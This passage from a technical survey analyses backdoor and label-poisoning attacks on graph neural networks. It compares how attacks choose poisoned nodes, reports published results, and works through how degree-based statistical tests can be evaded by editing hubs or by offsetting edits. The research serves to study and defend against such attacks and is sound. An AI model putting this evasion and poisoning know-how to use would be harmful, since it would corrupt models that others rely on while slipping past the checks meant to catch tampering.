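| Label, one training step | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Label, trained until it fits | 15.3 | 100 | 3.0 |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the last row counts shifts relative to the poisoned node's own shift. The hub's figure is higher in every row, by anywhere from about a third to more than thirtyfold.

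### Whether the most typical node is a hub

Real nodes do share features, especially within a class. In a simple model of this, each node's features are the class mean $\mu$ plus random individual variation of typical size $\sigma$. If all of $h$'s neighbours belong to its class and $z_h$ is the plain mean over $h$ and its $d$ neighbours, then $z_h$ lies about $\sigma/\sqrt{d+1}$ from $\mu$. This distance is $\sigma/2$ for a node with three links and $\sigma/10$ for the hub.

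The hub is therefore one of the most representative nodes of its class, which fits Dai and colleagues' suspicion that the most typical node might be a hub. Jeong and Donnat reach the same conclusion for plain averaging, where a higher degree gives a more certain estimate. This conclusion fails when the hub's neighbours belong to other classes, because its average then settles on a mixture of classes.

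Being close to the mean also changes how the harm spreads. In a single training step, a false label on the hub moves a typical classmate no further, on average, than a false label on an ordinary node does. The difference comes when the model tries to fit the label fully. A typical classmate then moves by a fraction of the poisoned node's own shift:

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2/(d+1)}.$$

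If $\sigma$ is twice the length of $\mu$, the fraction is 0.50 for the ordinary node and 0.96 for the hub. The model can use the ordinary node's peculiarities to learn it as an exception. The hub has almost none, so fitting its false label means shifting the model's predictions for the whole class.

In a GCN, the weights in a node's average needn't add up to one. For the hub they add up to about 5, so $z_h$ is about $5\mu$. This is in the same direction as the class centre, which is near $\mu$, but far from it. A training step on the hub's false label therefore does about five times as much harm to a typical node in its class as it would if the weights added up to one. But a method that measures typicality by distance from the centre would rank this hub as unrepresentative.

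UGBA measures that kind of distance between representations from a GCN. Its distance term may therefore lead the attacker to avoid some hubs even before the degree penalty applies. This is uncertain because UGBA's representations come from a trained network with nonlinear layers.

The stretching depends on the gap between a hub's degree and its neighbours' degrees. If the hub's 100 neighbours had 100 links each, its weights would add up to one, and it would be close to the centre. This is consistent with an upper limit that Jeong and Donnat prove on the length of a node's vector. At the GCN setting, the limit's main term doesn't depend on degree, and the remaining terms depend on the degree gap. They note that the limit may be loose.

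Subramonian and colleagues derive similar results for linear networks trained on correct labels. With symmetric normalisation, a node's representation scales roughly with the square root of its degree. Their upper bound on how much one training step can change a node's loss contains the square root of that node's degree and of each training node's degree. The product $z_h\cdot z_u$ behaves the same way when both nodes have neighbours of low degree. With plain mean aggregation, they find that the representations of hubs and low-degree nodes have the same centre, but those of hubs vary less around it. In that case, learning is not necessarily slower on low-degree nodes.

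One experiment compared the 100 highest-degree nodes in Citeseer with the 100 lowest-degree nodes. The loss fell faster on the hubs with symmetric normalisation, but the two curves overlapped for about the first 20 epochs with a plain mean. This supports the idea that a GCN learns more quickly from a hub's label, whether true or false. It is weak evidence about which nodes' predictions would change, because a node with a longer vector has both a larger lead for its correct class and a larger shift.

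*Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks* (Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar, 2022) studies random graphs in which some nodes attract more links than others of the same class. It proves that plain averaging preserves the class structure better than symmetric normalisation does. In its model, a node's own tendency to attract links cancels out of its plain average, so a hub and an ordinary node of the same class have the same expected $z$. An attacker facing a plain-mean model would therefore gain little per training step by relabelling the hub.

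A backdoor adds a trigger to the poisoned node, and the trigger has less effect on a hub. Suppose the trigger node joined to the poisoned node has three links. In a GCN, its weight in the poisoned node's average is 0.22 for the ordinary node and 0.05 for the hub. With a plain mean, the weights are 0.20 and 0.01. The trigger barely changes the hub's average, so training ties the false label to the hub's ordinary features more than to the trigger. That would weaken the backdoor and harm more of the other nodes in the hub's class. An attacker would therefore have a reason to avoid hubs even if nobody were trying to detect the attack.

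### When correct labels outvote a false one

The calculations so far treat the poisoned label almost in isolation, but the model also trains on correct labels, which matter most near the centre of a class. If 20 correct labels and one false one all belong to nodes with nearly the same $z$, the model fits them best by giving the target class a probability of 1/21 there, so no prediction changes. A highly representative hub in a well-labelled class may therefore be a fairly harmless place for one false label, despite the 0.96 above.

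Influence functions take the rest of the training set into account. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were removed or replaced, without retraining it. For the linear model, this amounts to replacing $z_h\cdot z_u$ with

$$z_h^{\top}H^{-1}z_u,$$

with some added coupling between classes. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which are large in directions that many training nodes share. Dividing by them shrinks the effect of a false label wherever plenty of correct labels already constrain the model.

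*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) applies such estimates to false labels in graphs, including the effect of replacing one training point with another. To test the argument against hubs, one could use the same approach to rank all nodes by the damage a false label on each would do, then compare that ranking with their degrees.

Triggers complicate the estimate because they add edges, which alter the averages as well as the learned weights. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) accounts for both effects, and its estimates are more accurate than those of earlier methods that left out the altered averages. Accuracy declines gradually as the number of simultaneous edits grows, so an estimate for one poisoned hub should be more reliable than one for an attack on 160 nodes.

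The strongest results on false labels are worst-case guarantees. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) calculates the most damage that a given number of false labels can do to a very wide network. Such a network behaves like a support vector machine, a simpler classifier in which each training label affects a prediction through the kernel between the labeled node and the node being classified. The worst combination of labels to flip can therefore be found exactly.

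They applied the method to the two largest classes of Cora-ML, another citation network, with 20 labelled nodes and 50 test nodes. For a GCN, the worst single false label changed 13.6% of the predictions on average, the worst two changed 44.4%, and the worst three changed 53.2%. The second label therefore added more changes than the first or the third. Going from four labels to five made no difference, and they don't know what causes this plateau. In a much smaller network of karate club members, a single false label halved a GCN's accuracy.

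Edges protected the model when the attacker could flip few labels. The worst single label flip changed 34% of predictions in a network that ignored the edges, compared with 13.6% in the GCN. Denser and more homophilic artificial graphs also made the model more robust at small and intermediate budgets. Edges evidently spread the benefit of correct labels too, which counts against the view that they mainly spread harm. With larger budgets, relying more on the graph made the model less robust. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Sabanayagam et al., 2024) reports a similar reversal for altered features. Whether plain averaging or symmetric normalisation was safer depended on the dataset.

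These guarantees cover whichever labels do the most damage, regardless of their nodes' degree. Checking how often those labels belong to hubs would directly test Dai and colleagues' second step. The test would have to use small graphs, because the exact method only scales to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, which are far smaller than OGB-arxiv.

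## Experiments that compare ways of choosing poisoned nodes

The calculations on simple graphs suggest that a false label on a hub does more harm than one on an ordinary node, though how much more depends on the model and the hub's surroundings. To test this on real graphs, an experimenter would change only the choice of poisoned nodes and measure both the attack's success rate and clean accuracy. Few published experiments do this, and most compare complete attacks, which differ in their triggers as well as their nodes.

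### UGBA against random choice

Dai and colleagues tested UGBA on four graphs. Before each attack they set aside a fifth of the nodes, half to measure the attack's success rate and half to measure clean accuracy. A tenth of the nodes had labels for training. The 160 papers that UGBA poisoned, out of 169,343 in OGB-arxiv, therefore had just under 1% of the training labels, while the ten it poisoned in Cora had about 3.6%. They trained three types of model on every poisoned graph, five times each: a GCN, GraphSAGE, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

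The strongest competing attack was GTA. Like UGBA, it uses a small neural network to design a trigger for each node, but it picks the poisoned nodes at random and doesn't require a trigger to resemble its surroundings. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded on an average of 96.6% of triggered nodes across the three models, compared with 75.0% for GTA. Dai and colleagues attribute UGBA's lead to how it chooses nodes, but the success rates for each model, in per cent, make that less clear.

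| Dataset | GCN: GTA | GCN: UGBA | GraphSAGE: GTA | GraphSAGE: UGBA | GAT: GTA | GAT: UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| Pubmed | 92.8 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Flickr | 99.9 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 66.2 | 96.5 |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2 | 98.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 100 |

On Cora and Flickr, GTA did at least as well as UGBA against the GCN and GraphSAGE. Its lower average on those graphs comes entirely from the GAT, where its results swung widely between runs, with standard deviations of 28 and 35 points. Random choice was evidently good enough for the other two models. Only on OGB-arxiv does UGBA have a large lead with both a GCN and GraphSAGE. (The paper's summary gives lower Pubmed averages than these figures imply, 86.6% for GTA and 92.3% for UGBA, but the gap between the attacks is about the same.)

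The ablation in Dai and colleagues' paper is a better test of the selection method. They kept UGBA's trigger generator but replaced its chosen nodes with random ones, and retuned each version's settings to keep the comparison fair. On Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, the full attack had a higher success rate with and without defences, and its results varied less from run to run. Choosing nodes deliberately therefore seems to help an attacker who can poison only a few.

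The ablation replaces the whole selection procedure with random choice. This removes the clusters, the even spread over classes, the preference for nodes near a centre and the degree penalty all together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Dai and colleagues also varied two settings that control how closely the triggers must resemble their surroundings, but they report no test that varies $\lambda$, the weight on degree, so they didn't measure what the penalty contributes.

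This would be easy to test by setting $\lambda$ to zero and then to several higher values, while keeping the clusters, the budget and the trigger generator fixed. Besides the success rate and clean accuracy, the results would need to include the degrees of the chosen nodes, because changing $\lambda$ may not change which nodes are selected. They should also include accuracy on the poisoned nodes' neighbours, since the argument against choosing hubs is that it harms those neighbours. On a large graph, overall accuracy could barely change even if a few hundred neighbours were misclassified.

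Wu and colleagues also compared their selection method only with random choice. On Flickr, random choice gave a lower success rate, lower clean accuracy and more variable results than the full selection method. This supports the idea that careful selection can protect accuracy, at least after condensation.

### The cost in clean accuracy

If attacks are detectable because they put false labels on hubs, an attack that avoids hubs should lower clean accuracy less than one that picks nodes at random. Dai and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Besides GTA, they tested two versions of SBA, an earlier attack that also picks nodes at random but uses hand-designed triggers. SBA-Samp copies its trigger features from real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution fitted to real nodes. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

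| Dataset | No attack | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Pubmed | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Flickr | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 46.1 |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.5 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.1 |

On OGB-arxiv, the result was the reverse of the prediction. The three attacks that used random nodes left accuracy within 0.1 points of its level on the untouched graph, while UGBA, whose score is supposed to limit the damage, lowered it by 1.4 points, or about 240 extra errors in 16,900 test papers. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the GCN, 2.0 for GraphSAGE and 0.5 for the GAT. The drops for the GCN and GraphSAGE were well beyond the variation between runs, which was about half a point.

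The attacks caused no comparable loss on the other graphs. Three of the four raised accuracy on Cora by up to 1.7 points, but Cora has only about 270 test papers, so the largest gain is four or five more papers classified correctly. A drop of a point or two is hard to detect on small citation networks.

Poisoning randomly chosen nodes barely changed clean accuracy even in the larger attack mentioned earlier, where GTA poisoned 2,400 nodes on OGB-arxiv, 15 times UGBA's budget. With the same number of nodes, accuracy was 65.1% under SBA-Samp and 65.2% under SBA-Gen, compared with 65.5% on the untouched graph. If hubs are the 1% of nodes with the highest degree, a random set of 2,400 should contain about 24 of them. Poisoning those hubs and more than 2,300 other nodes therefore lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

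UGBA's 1.4-point loss has at least three possible causes, two of which depend on which nodes the program poisoned. If it followed the printed rule, it poisoned hubs, and the loss would fit the argument against hubs. If it instead chose typical nodes of low degree, the loss could come from how representative those nodes are, because a model has difficulty learning a false label on a typical node as an exception. The attacker wants representative nodes, and the degree penalty would have failed to prevent the loss they cause.

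The triggers could also be responsible. UGBA's triggers resemble ordinary nodes, so a model that learns to associate them with the target class may assign some clean nodes to that class too. GTA's triggers are easier to tell apart from ordinary nodes. The random-choice version of UGBA could help separate these causes, because it keeps the triggers and changes only which nodes are poisoned. But Dai and colleagues discuss that version's success rate and not its clean accuracy.

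A later rerun of UGBA didn't reproduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used UGBA as a baseline on versions of Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv in which each node has a full text. The budget was 1% of the unlabelled training nodes, or about 1,000 papers on OGB-arxiv. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded on 97.9% of triggered nodes and GTA on 74.2%, close to the original results. Clean accuracy was 57.3% without an attack, 57.5% under UGBA and 58.8% under GTA, so it was again lower under UGBA than under GTA, but no lower than without an attack. On Pubmed, GTA had the higher success rate, 95.8% against 92.2%.

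The accuracy figures in this rerun deserve some caution. On Cora, Luo and colleagues report 77.8% for the untouched model and 86.7% for a model poisoned with their own attack. Poisoning shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the two figures may come from different set-ups.

The way an attack makes its triggers can affect accuracy far more than any of the differences above. Wu and colleagues adapted DOORPING, an attack designed for condensed image data, and used their own selection method to choose its nodes. In one setting on Citeseer, clean accuracy was 73.8% without an attack, 73.0% under their attack and 55.5% under DOORPING. An operator would probably notice the drop under DOORPING. Both attacks chose nodes in the same way, so the choice of nodes can't explain the gap between them.

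### An attack that prefers hubs

GBAST, which picks nodes with high degree and high closeness centrality, is the closest to an opposite of UGBA. Dai and colleagues compared the two on Pubmed with a GCN. The success rate was 96.3% for UGBA (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 55.1% for GBAST (standard deviation 11.4 points). Dai and colleagues present the gap as evidence for their clustering method.

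However, GBAST also builds its triggers differently, using subgraphs instead of generating a trigger to suit each node. Results for the other attacks on the same graph and model suggest how much this difference could matter.

| Attack | Choice of nodes | Trigger | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | Random | Hand-designed | 26.4 |
| SBA-Gen | Random | Hand-designed | 28.8 |
| GBAST | High degree and closeness | Based on subgraphs | 55.1 |
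| GTA | Random | Learned for each node | 92.8 |
| UGBA | Clusters and degree penalty | Learned for each node | 96.3 |

Among the attacks that choose nodes at random, replacing a hand-designed trigger with a learned one raises the success rate from under 30% to over 90%. GTA gets within four points of UGBA without any selection method, so the triggers alone could account for nearly all of GBAST's shortfall. GBAST also did about twice as well as the SBA attacks, so the table is no evidence that central nodes are bad choices. They might even be better than random ones, though GBAST and the SBA attacks also use different triggers.

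The comparison also doesn't test whether poisoning hubs makes an attack easier to detect. GBAST's clean accuracy would help answer that, but Dai and colleagues report only its success rates. A clearer experiment would also attach UGBA's triggers to the nodes GBAST selects and GBAST's triggers to the nodes UGBA selects, so that all four combinations of selection method and trigger could be compared.

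### Typical nodes or uncertain ones

Two attacks from March 2026 select nodes that are hard for a model to classify, almost the opposite of UGBA, which favors typical nodes. Neither attack's selection score includes a term for node degree.

Luo and colleagues' attack, TAGBD, changes only the text attached to nodes, such as the abstract of a paper or a user's profile, and leaves the edges alone. The attacker trains a surrogate model and measures its uncertainty about each unlabelled node $v$ by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

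$$U(v) = -\sum_{c} p_c(v)\log p_c(v).$$

With three classes, a node with equal probabilities scores 1.10 and a node with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.11. The attacker picks the highest-scoring nodes, including at least one from every class, and gives them false labels. The attacker expects such nodes to lie near the boundary between classes and to be easy to push across it.

The ablation on OGB-arxiv is one of the few that change only how nodes are selected and report both attack success and clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues inserted the trigger in two ways, by replacing a node's whole text and by appending a phrase to it. All figures are percentages.

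| Version | Success, replaced text | Clean accuracy, replaced text | Success, appended phrase | Clean accuracy, appended phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, uncertain nodes | 99.7 | 60.5 | 93.2 | 64.6 |
| Random nodes | 89.3 | 64.4 | 79.4 | 64.7 |
| Uncertain nodes, triggers made from text alone | 85.5 | 64.9 | 76.3 | 64.8 |

Choosing uncertain nodes instead of random ones raised the success rate by 10 points with replaced text and 14 points with an appended phrase. It also lowered clean accuracy by almost four points with replaced text, but hardly changed it with an appended phrase. If these figures are reliable, the selection that makes an attack strongest can also make it easier to notice, even when the attacker ignores degree.

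In the last row, the attacker still poisons uncertain nodes but generates the trigger from the text alone, ignoring the graph, and accuracy stays at 64.9%. The drop in accuracy apparently requires both the uncertain nodes and the stronger trigger. Similarly, in an experiment that varied degree, a poisoned hub might be harmless with one kind of trigger and damaging with another.

UGBA beats random choice by picking typical nodes, and TAGBD beats it by picking uncertain ones, which is puzzling because both use false labels. Both methods also spread the poisoned nodes over the classes, whereas a random sample from OGB-arxiv's 40 classes will contain few or no nodes from the smallest ones. Part of the advantage in both ablations may come from covering those classes, in which case typicality and uncertainty matter less than the papers suggest. Choosing nodes at random with a fixed quota for each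 class would test this.

In one variant of their attack, Wu and colleagues poisoned nodes in a single class instead of spreading them out, then attacked only nodes from that class. The success rate stayed at 100% on Cora and Citeseer, and clean accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower than with the usual version. This suggests that an attacker who cares about only one class has little need for a diverse set of poisoned nodes.

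The other attack from March 2026 is BA-Logic, which leaves all labels correct. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027) consider an attacker who can attach triggers only to nodes that already belong to the target class. They recommend avoiding typical nodes, although Dai was also the first author of the UGBA paper.

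The reason lies in what the model has to explain. When a typical node has a false label, its own features point to another class, so the trigger is the best available clue to the label. When the label is true, a typical node's features already account for it and the model can ignore the trigger. An atypical member of the class gives the model more reason to rely on the trigger. BA-Logic's score for a node $v$ is

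$$\big(1-p_t(v)\big)-\sum_c p_c(v)\log p_c(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that a clean model gives to the target class. A node with probabilities of 0.4 for the target class and 0.3 for each of two others scores 1.69. A typical member of the class, with 0.98 for the target class, scores 0.13.

Zhang and colleagues chose the poisoned nodes at random instead on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, and found that the success rate fell and varied more between runs. They also removed the part of the training objective that makes the model treat the trigger as important, and describe the resulting loss of performance as large. They don't describe the loss from choosing nodes at random that way.

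Other results in the paper support this. In a version of UGBA that keeps labels true, increasing the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed from 100 to 300 raised the success rate only from 71.1% to 71.5%. For GTA, the rate rose from 38.4% to 38.7%. BA-Logic reached 96.8% on Pubmed with a GCN, with clean accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 86.4% for an untouched model. With true labels, the design of the trigger seems to matter much more than the number of nodes that carry it.

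Choosing nodes that the model is unsure about may lead an attacker to avoid hubs, even without a degree penalty. Models tend to be more confident about hubs, so many uncertain nodes probably have few neighbours. The exception would be a hub that links several classes, such as a methods paper cited across many fields. Its neighbours belong to different classes, which can make the model unsure about it, so the attacker might choose it.

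Zhang and colleagues also support the earlier point that a hub dilutes its trigger. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive an upper limit on the probability that a model puts a triggered node in the target class. If triggers make up less than half of the neighbours that matter most to the prediction, the limit shrinks exponentially as the number of those neighbours grows. In their experiments, graphs with a higher average degree needed a stronger push to make the trigger outweigh the clean neighbours.

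### Degree and importance inside the trigger

Some experiments mention node degree or "important" positions but don't compare poisoned nodes. They are easy to mistake for evidence about poisoned hubs.

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, poison nodes with features copied from a hub. The attacker finds the labelled node of the target class with the highest degree and copies its largest feature values into the same positions in the poisoned nodes, whose labels remain true. Later, the attacker copies the same values into any node they want the model to misclassify. Xing and colleagues argue that a node with many neighbours has many nodes similar to it, so its features will look natural in other nodes. They therefore think a hub helps to hide the attack, whereas Dai and colleagues regard a hub as a risk.

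They then repeated the attack with the lowest-degree node as the donor. The table shows their success rates for GraphSAGE with a poisoning rate of 4%, averaged over all target classes.

| Dataset | Highest-degree donor (%) | Lowest-degree donor (%) | Classes where the lowest-degree donor did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.2 | 73.0 | 4 of 7 |
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 77.1 | 4 of 6 |
| Flickr | 90.1 | 85.0 | 3 of 7 |

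Changing the donor's degree did not consistently raise or lower the success rate, and Xing and colleagues conclude that degree has little effect compared with the donor's features. The rate still changed a lot in individual classes. On Flickr, switching to the lowest-degree donor raised it from 38.3% to 82.8% in one class and cut it from 98.6% to 26.6% in another. Each class had only one donor, so chance differences in donors' features could easily hide a modest effect of degree.

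The range of degrees may also have been narrow. Cora and Citeseer have only 20 labelled nodes per class, and the highest-degree node among those 20 might not be a hub in the whole network. The donor's degree also doesn't affect how far a false label spreads, because the attack uses no false labels, and the attack doesn't use degree to select the nodes that receive the trigger.

For comparison, Xing and colleagues also put their trigger on randomly chosen nodes and gave those nodes false labels in the same paper. With a larger trigger, covering 5% of the features, this version had an average success rate of 95.8% across the target classes on Cora with GraphSAGE, compared with 80.4% for the version with true labels. A strong trigger made careful selection unnecessary on this small graph. The attacker needs more power than UGBA's, since the trigger changes a victim's own features instead of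 adding new neighbours.

*Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) compares the "most important" and "least important" areas of a sample, which for node classification are positions within one node's list of features. The attacker runs GNNExplainer, which estimates which inputs contributed most to a prediction, and then overwrites either the most or the least influential 5% of the features (about 72 of 1,433 words on Cora). In both cases, the attacker poisons a randomly chosen tenth of the training nodes.

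| Success rate (%) | Most important features | Least important features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| Cora, GAT | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 98.5 | 99.9 |

Triggers placed in the least important features worked better every time, though the difference was large only for the GCN on Cora. In that case, the model still assigned the nodes that resisted the attack to their original classes. Xu and colleagues think that a model trained with triggers in the most important positions still recognises the features of the original class as well as the trigger. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in all eight cases, and the trigger's position hardly affected the size of the fall. These results don't show whether an important node, such as a hub, would be a good or bad choice for poisoning.

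Xu and colleagues left classification of whole graphs for later work. In that task, the attacker chooses where in each graph to put the trigger, so an experiment could compare central and outlying nodes, though it couldn't test the claim about harm to a hub's neighbours. Zhang and colleagues extended BA-Logic to whole graphs, including molecules, and it had a higher success rate than three rival attacks. They again compared complete attacks and didn't test central positions separately.

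### Experiments that leave hubs out

Another approach is to test what an attacker can do without access to hubs. Ma, Ding and Mei did this in their 2020 experiments with the random-walk importance score, barring the attacker from the 10% or 30% of nodes with the highest degree. They did so because an attacker on a social network is more likely to control a few ordinary accounts than a celebrity's, not because of concerns about detection.

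The attacks still lowered accuracy, so an attacker doesn't need the biggest hubs to do damage. A node's reach depends on its surroundings as well as its degree, so the biggest hubs don't always have the greatest reach. Where they do, an attacker who can't use them can poison more ordinary nodes instead. In the earlier two-layer example, about 19 ordinary nodes would match the hub's importance score.

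These were evasion attacks, so they involved no false labels or triggers. Comparing the 10% and 30% limits shows how much the nodes between those limits add. The results can't show the effect of attacking the largest hubs, because those are in the top tenth of nodes, which both limits exclude.

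## Statistical tests that compare the whole graph before and after

Researchers often judge whether an attack is noticeable by comparing the graph before and after it. They usually compare the two degree distributions. This comparison responds much more strongly to edits at ordinary nodes than to edits at hubs, so it is less likely to detect an attacker who alters hubs.

### Nettack's likelihood-ratio test

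Before Nettack changes an edge, it tests whether the degree distribution would still resemble the original graph's. Zügner and colleagues assume that degrees follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a minimum degree $d_{\min}$ and ignore all nodes below it. For the remaining $n$ nodes, with degrees $d_i$, estimate the exponent:

$$\alpha = 1 + n\Big[\sum_i \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}$$

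2. Calculate the log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted power law explains the degrees. Writing $R$ for the sum of the log degrees, $\sum_i \log d_i$, the standard formula is

$$\ell = n\log(\alpha-1) + n(\alpha-1)\log\big(d_{\min}-\tfrac12\big) - \alpha R.$$

3. Do this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the two lists of degrees combined. Then compare two separate power laws with a single shared one:

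$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{combined}})$$

4. Allow the change only if $\Lambda$ is below 0.004.

The paper gives a slightly different log-likelihood, with a plus sign before the term in $R$. The sign looks like a misprint, because a power law makes high degrees less likely. With either sign, the test depends on the degrees only through $n$ and $R$.

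The threshold of 0.004 is unusually strict. If both lists of degrees were independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Statisticians usually reject a shared distribution when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance one time in 20. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing an attack than about raising a false alarm. They therefore set the critical p-value at 0.95, which they call very conservative, so the test would reject 95% of pairs of samples that came from the same power law.

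However, the 95% figure doesn't apply to an attacked graph, because the attacked graph is an edited copy of the original, not an independent sample. With no edits, the two lists are identical and $\Lambda$ is zero. A more useful measure is the number of edits an attacker can make before $\Lambda$ reaches 0.004.

The constraint did little to stop Nettack in tests on a surrogate model for Cora-ML. Without the constraint, each change moved the degree distribution further from the original.

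Nettack also checks added features against pairs of words that already occur together in the original graph. Without this check, the attack added words such as "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, which a reader could easily spot. The check doesn't use a node's degree, so it works the same way for hubs as for other nodes.

### Why edits at hubs barely register

Adding an edge to a node with two neighbours raises its log degree by $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.405. Adding one to a hub with 100 neighbours raises its log degree by $\ln(101/100)$, or about 0.010. The edit to the two-neighbour node therefore changes $R$ about 40 times as much.

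To see what this means for the threshold, suppose a graph has 2,000 nodes at or above a minimum degree of 2 and a fitted exponent of 2. For small edits that leave $n$ unchanged, the statistic is then approximately

$$\Lambda \approx \frac{(\Delta R)^2}{2n},$$

where $\Delta R$ is the change in $R$. The test allows a change of up to 4. An attacker could add four edges between separate pairs of degree-2 nodes, but a fifth would take the total to 4.05. By contrast, the attacker could link 20 previously unconnected hubs of degree 100 to one another, using 190 edges, and change $R$ by only 3.5. With the usual threshold of 3.84, the limit for pairs of degree-2 nodes would rise from four edges to 152.

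Edits can also cancel each other out. Deleting an edge from a node of degree 3 lowers $R$ by 0.405, which offsets an edge added to a node of degree 2. Adding an edge to a node just below the minimum degree has a similar effect, because a node that goes from one neighbour to two joins the sample with a low degree and pulls the average log degree down. An attacker who checks the statistic after every edit can use these effects to stay below the threshold.

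The test also assumes that a power law describes the graph reasonably well. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that some real networks don't follow one. For this reason, they dropped the test when they ran Nettack on one kind of artificial graph.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on degree, clustering and homophily

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no power law. For each value $x$, it compares the share of nodes at or below $x$ in the original graph, $F(x)$, with the share in the altered graph, $F'(x)$. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

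$$D = \max_x |F(x) - F'(x)|$$

For two graphs of $n$ nodes each, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.92/\sqrt{n}$. This threshold is 3.7% for Cora and 0.47% for OGB-arxiv, so the test is more sensitive on larger graphs.

Researchers apply the test to three properties of nodes.

- **Degree.** Raising a node's degree from 2 to 3 and raising a hub's from 100 to 101 each change $F$ by $1/n$ at one point. But many nodes have degree 2, so edits to them add up at the same point, while hubs usually have different degrees and their edits are spread out. A single hub could gain 1,000 edges and still contribute no more than $1/n$ to the gap, although the nodes at the other ends of those edges would change too.
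- **Clustering coefficient.** This is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. If a node with $d$ neighbours gains one with no links to the others, its coefficient is multiplied by $(d-1)/(d+1)$. For a node with two linked neighbours, it falls from 1 to 0.33. For a hub of degree 100, it falls by only 2%.
- **Node homophily.** This is the cosine similarity between a node's features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, in which a neighbour of degree $d$ has a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. One new neighbour usually makes little difference to a hub's sum. However, the hub's own weight in its neighbours' sums also falls, by about 0.5% if its degree goes from 100 to 101. For a node going from three neighbours to four, the fall is 13%.

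None of these tests uses labels. If an attacker gives a hub a false label without changing its features or edges, all three distributions and Nettack's statistic stay the same. The whole-graph tests therefore can't detect the false labels that worried Dai and colleagues in backdoor attacks.

### Low-degree attacks are easier to notice

In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) studied an attack that adds edges between nodes of low centrality, such as those with the fewest neighbours. They expected it to alter the degree distribution noticeably, because one extra edge is a large change for such a node. They also expected it to reduce clustering, because the linked nodes probably share few neighbours.

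In tests of Structack and other attacks, an attack counted as unnoticeable if KS tests found no significant difference in either degree or clustering at the 5% level. Each attack was tested at 13 sizes, from 0.1% to 20% of the graph's edges. On Cora, the version of Structack that selects nodes by degree went unnoticed only up to 0.75%, compared with 2.5% for randomly placed edges and 7.5% for a gradient-based attack called PGD. On the much larger Pubmed graph, the limits were closer together, at 0.3% for Structack, 0.5% for random edges and 0.4% for PGD.

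A simple calculation explains Structack's limits. If every node it selects starts with one neighbour and gains one edge, $k$ added edges move $2k$ nodes from degree 1 to degree 2, which creates a gap of $2k/n$. The gap becomes significant when $2k$ exceeds about $1.92\sqrt{n}$. The table compares this limit with the numbers of edges that the reported percentages imply.

| Graph | Calculated limit (edges) | Largest attack that passed | Next size tested, which failed |
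|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 44 | 36 | 91 |
| Cora | 47 | 38 | 50 |
| Cora-ML | 50 | 39 | 59 |
| Political blogs | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| Pubmed | 134 | 132 | 177 |

The calculated limit falls in the right range for all five graphs, which suggests the degree test alone was enough to catch the attack. A version that selects nodes by betweenness, meaning how often a node lies on shortest paths between others, did slightly better on Cora and Cora-ML. Hussain and colleagues found that the choice of nodes affected noticeability more than the choice of pairs to link.

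Structack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.4% to about 79% by adding 5% extra edges. The tests would have flagged Structack at that size on every graph, so the evidence that it can pass them comes from attacks of a different size.

Hussain and colleagues didn't run the tests on an attack that links hubs, but its largest possible effect on the degree distribution is easy to calculate. Their version of Cora has 2,485 nodes, so the top 1% by degree is about 25 nodes. Changing only those nodes can't create a gap of more than 1% between the degree distributions before and after, and the test needs a gap of 3.9%. An attacker could therefore add or remove any number of edges among these hubs without a significant result from the degree test. Such an attack would probably do less damage to a GCN, because a GCN gives low weight to edges between hubs.

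### Attacks that adapt to the test

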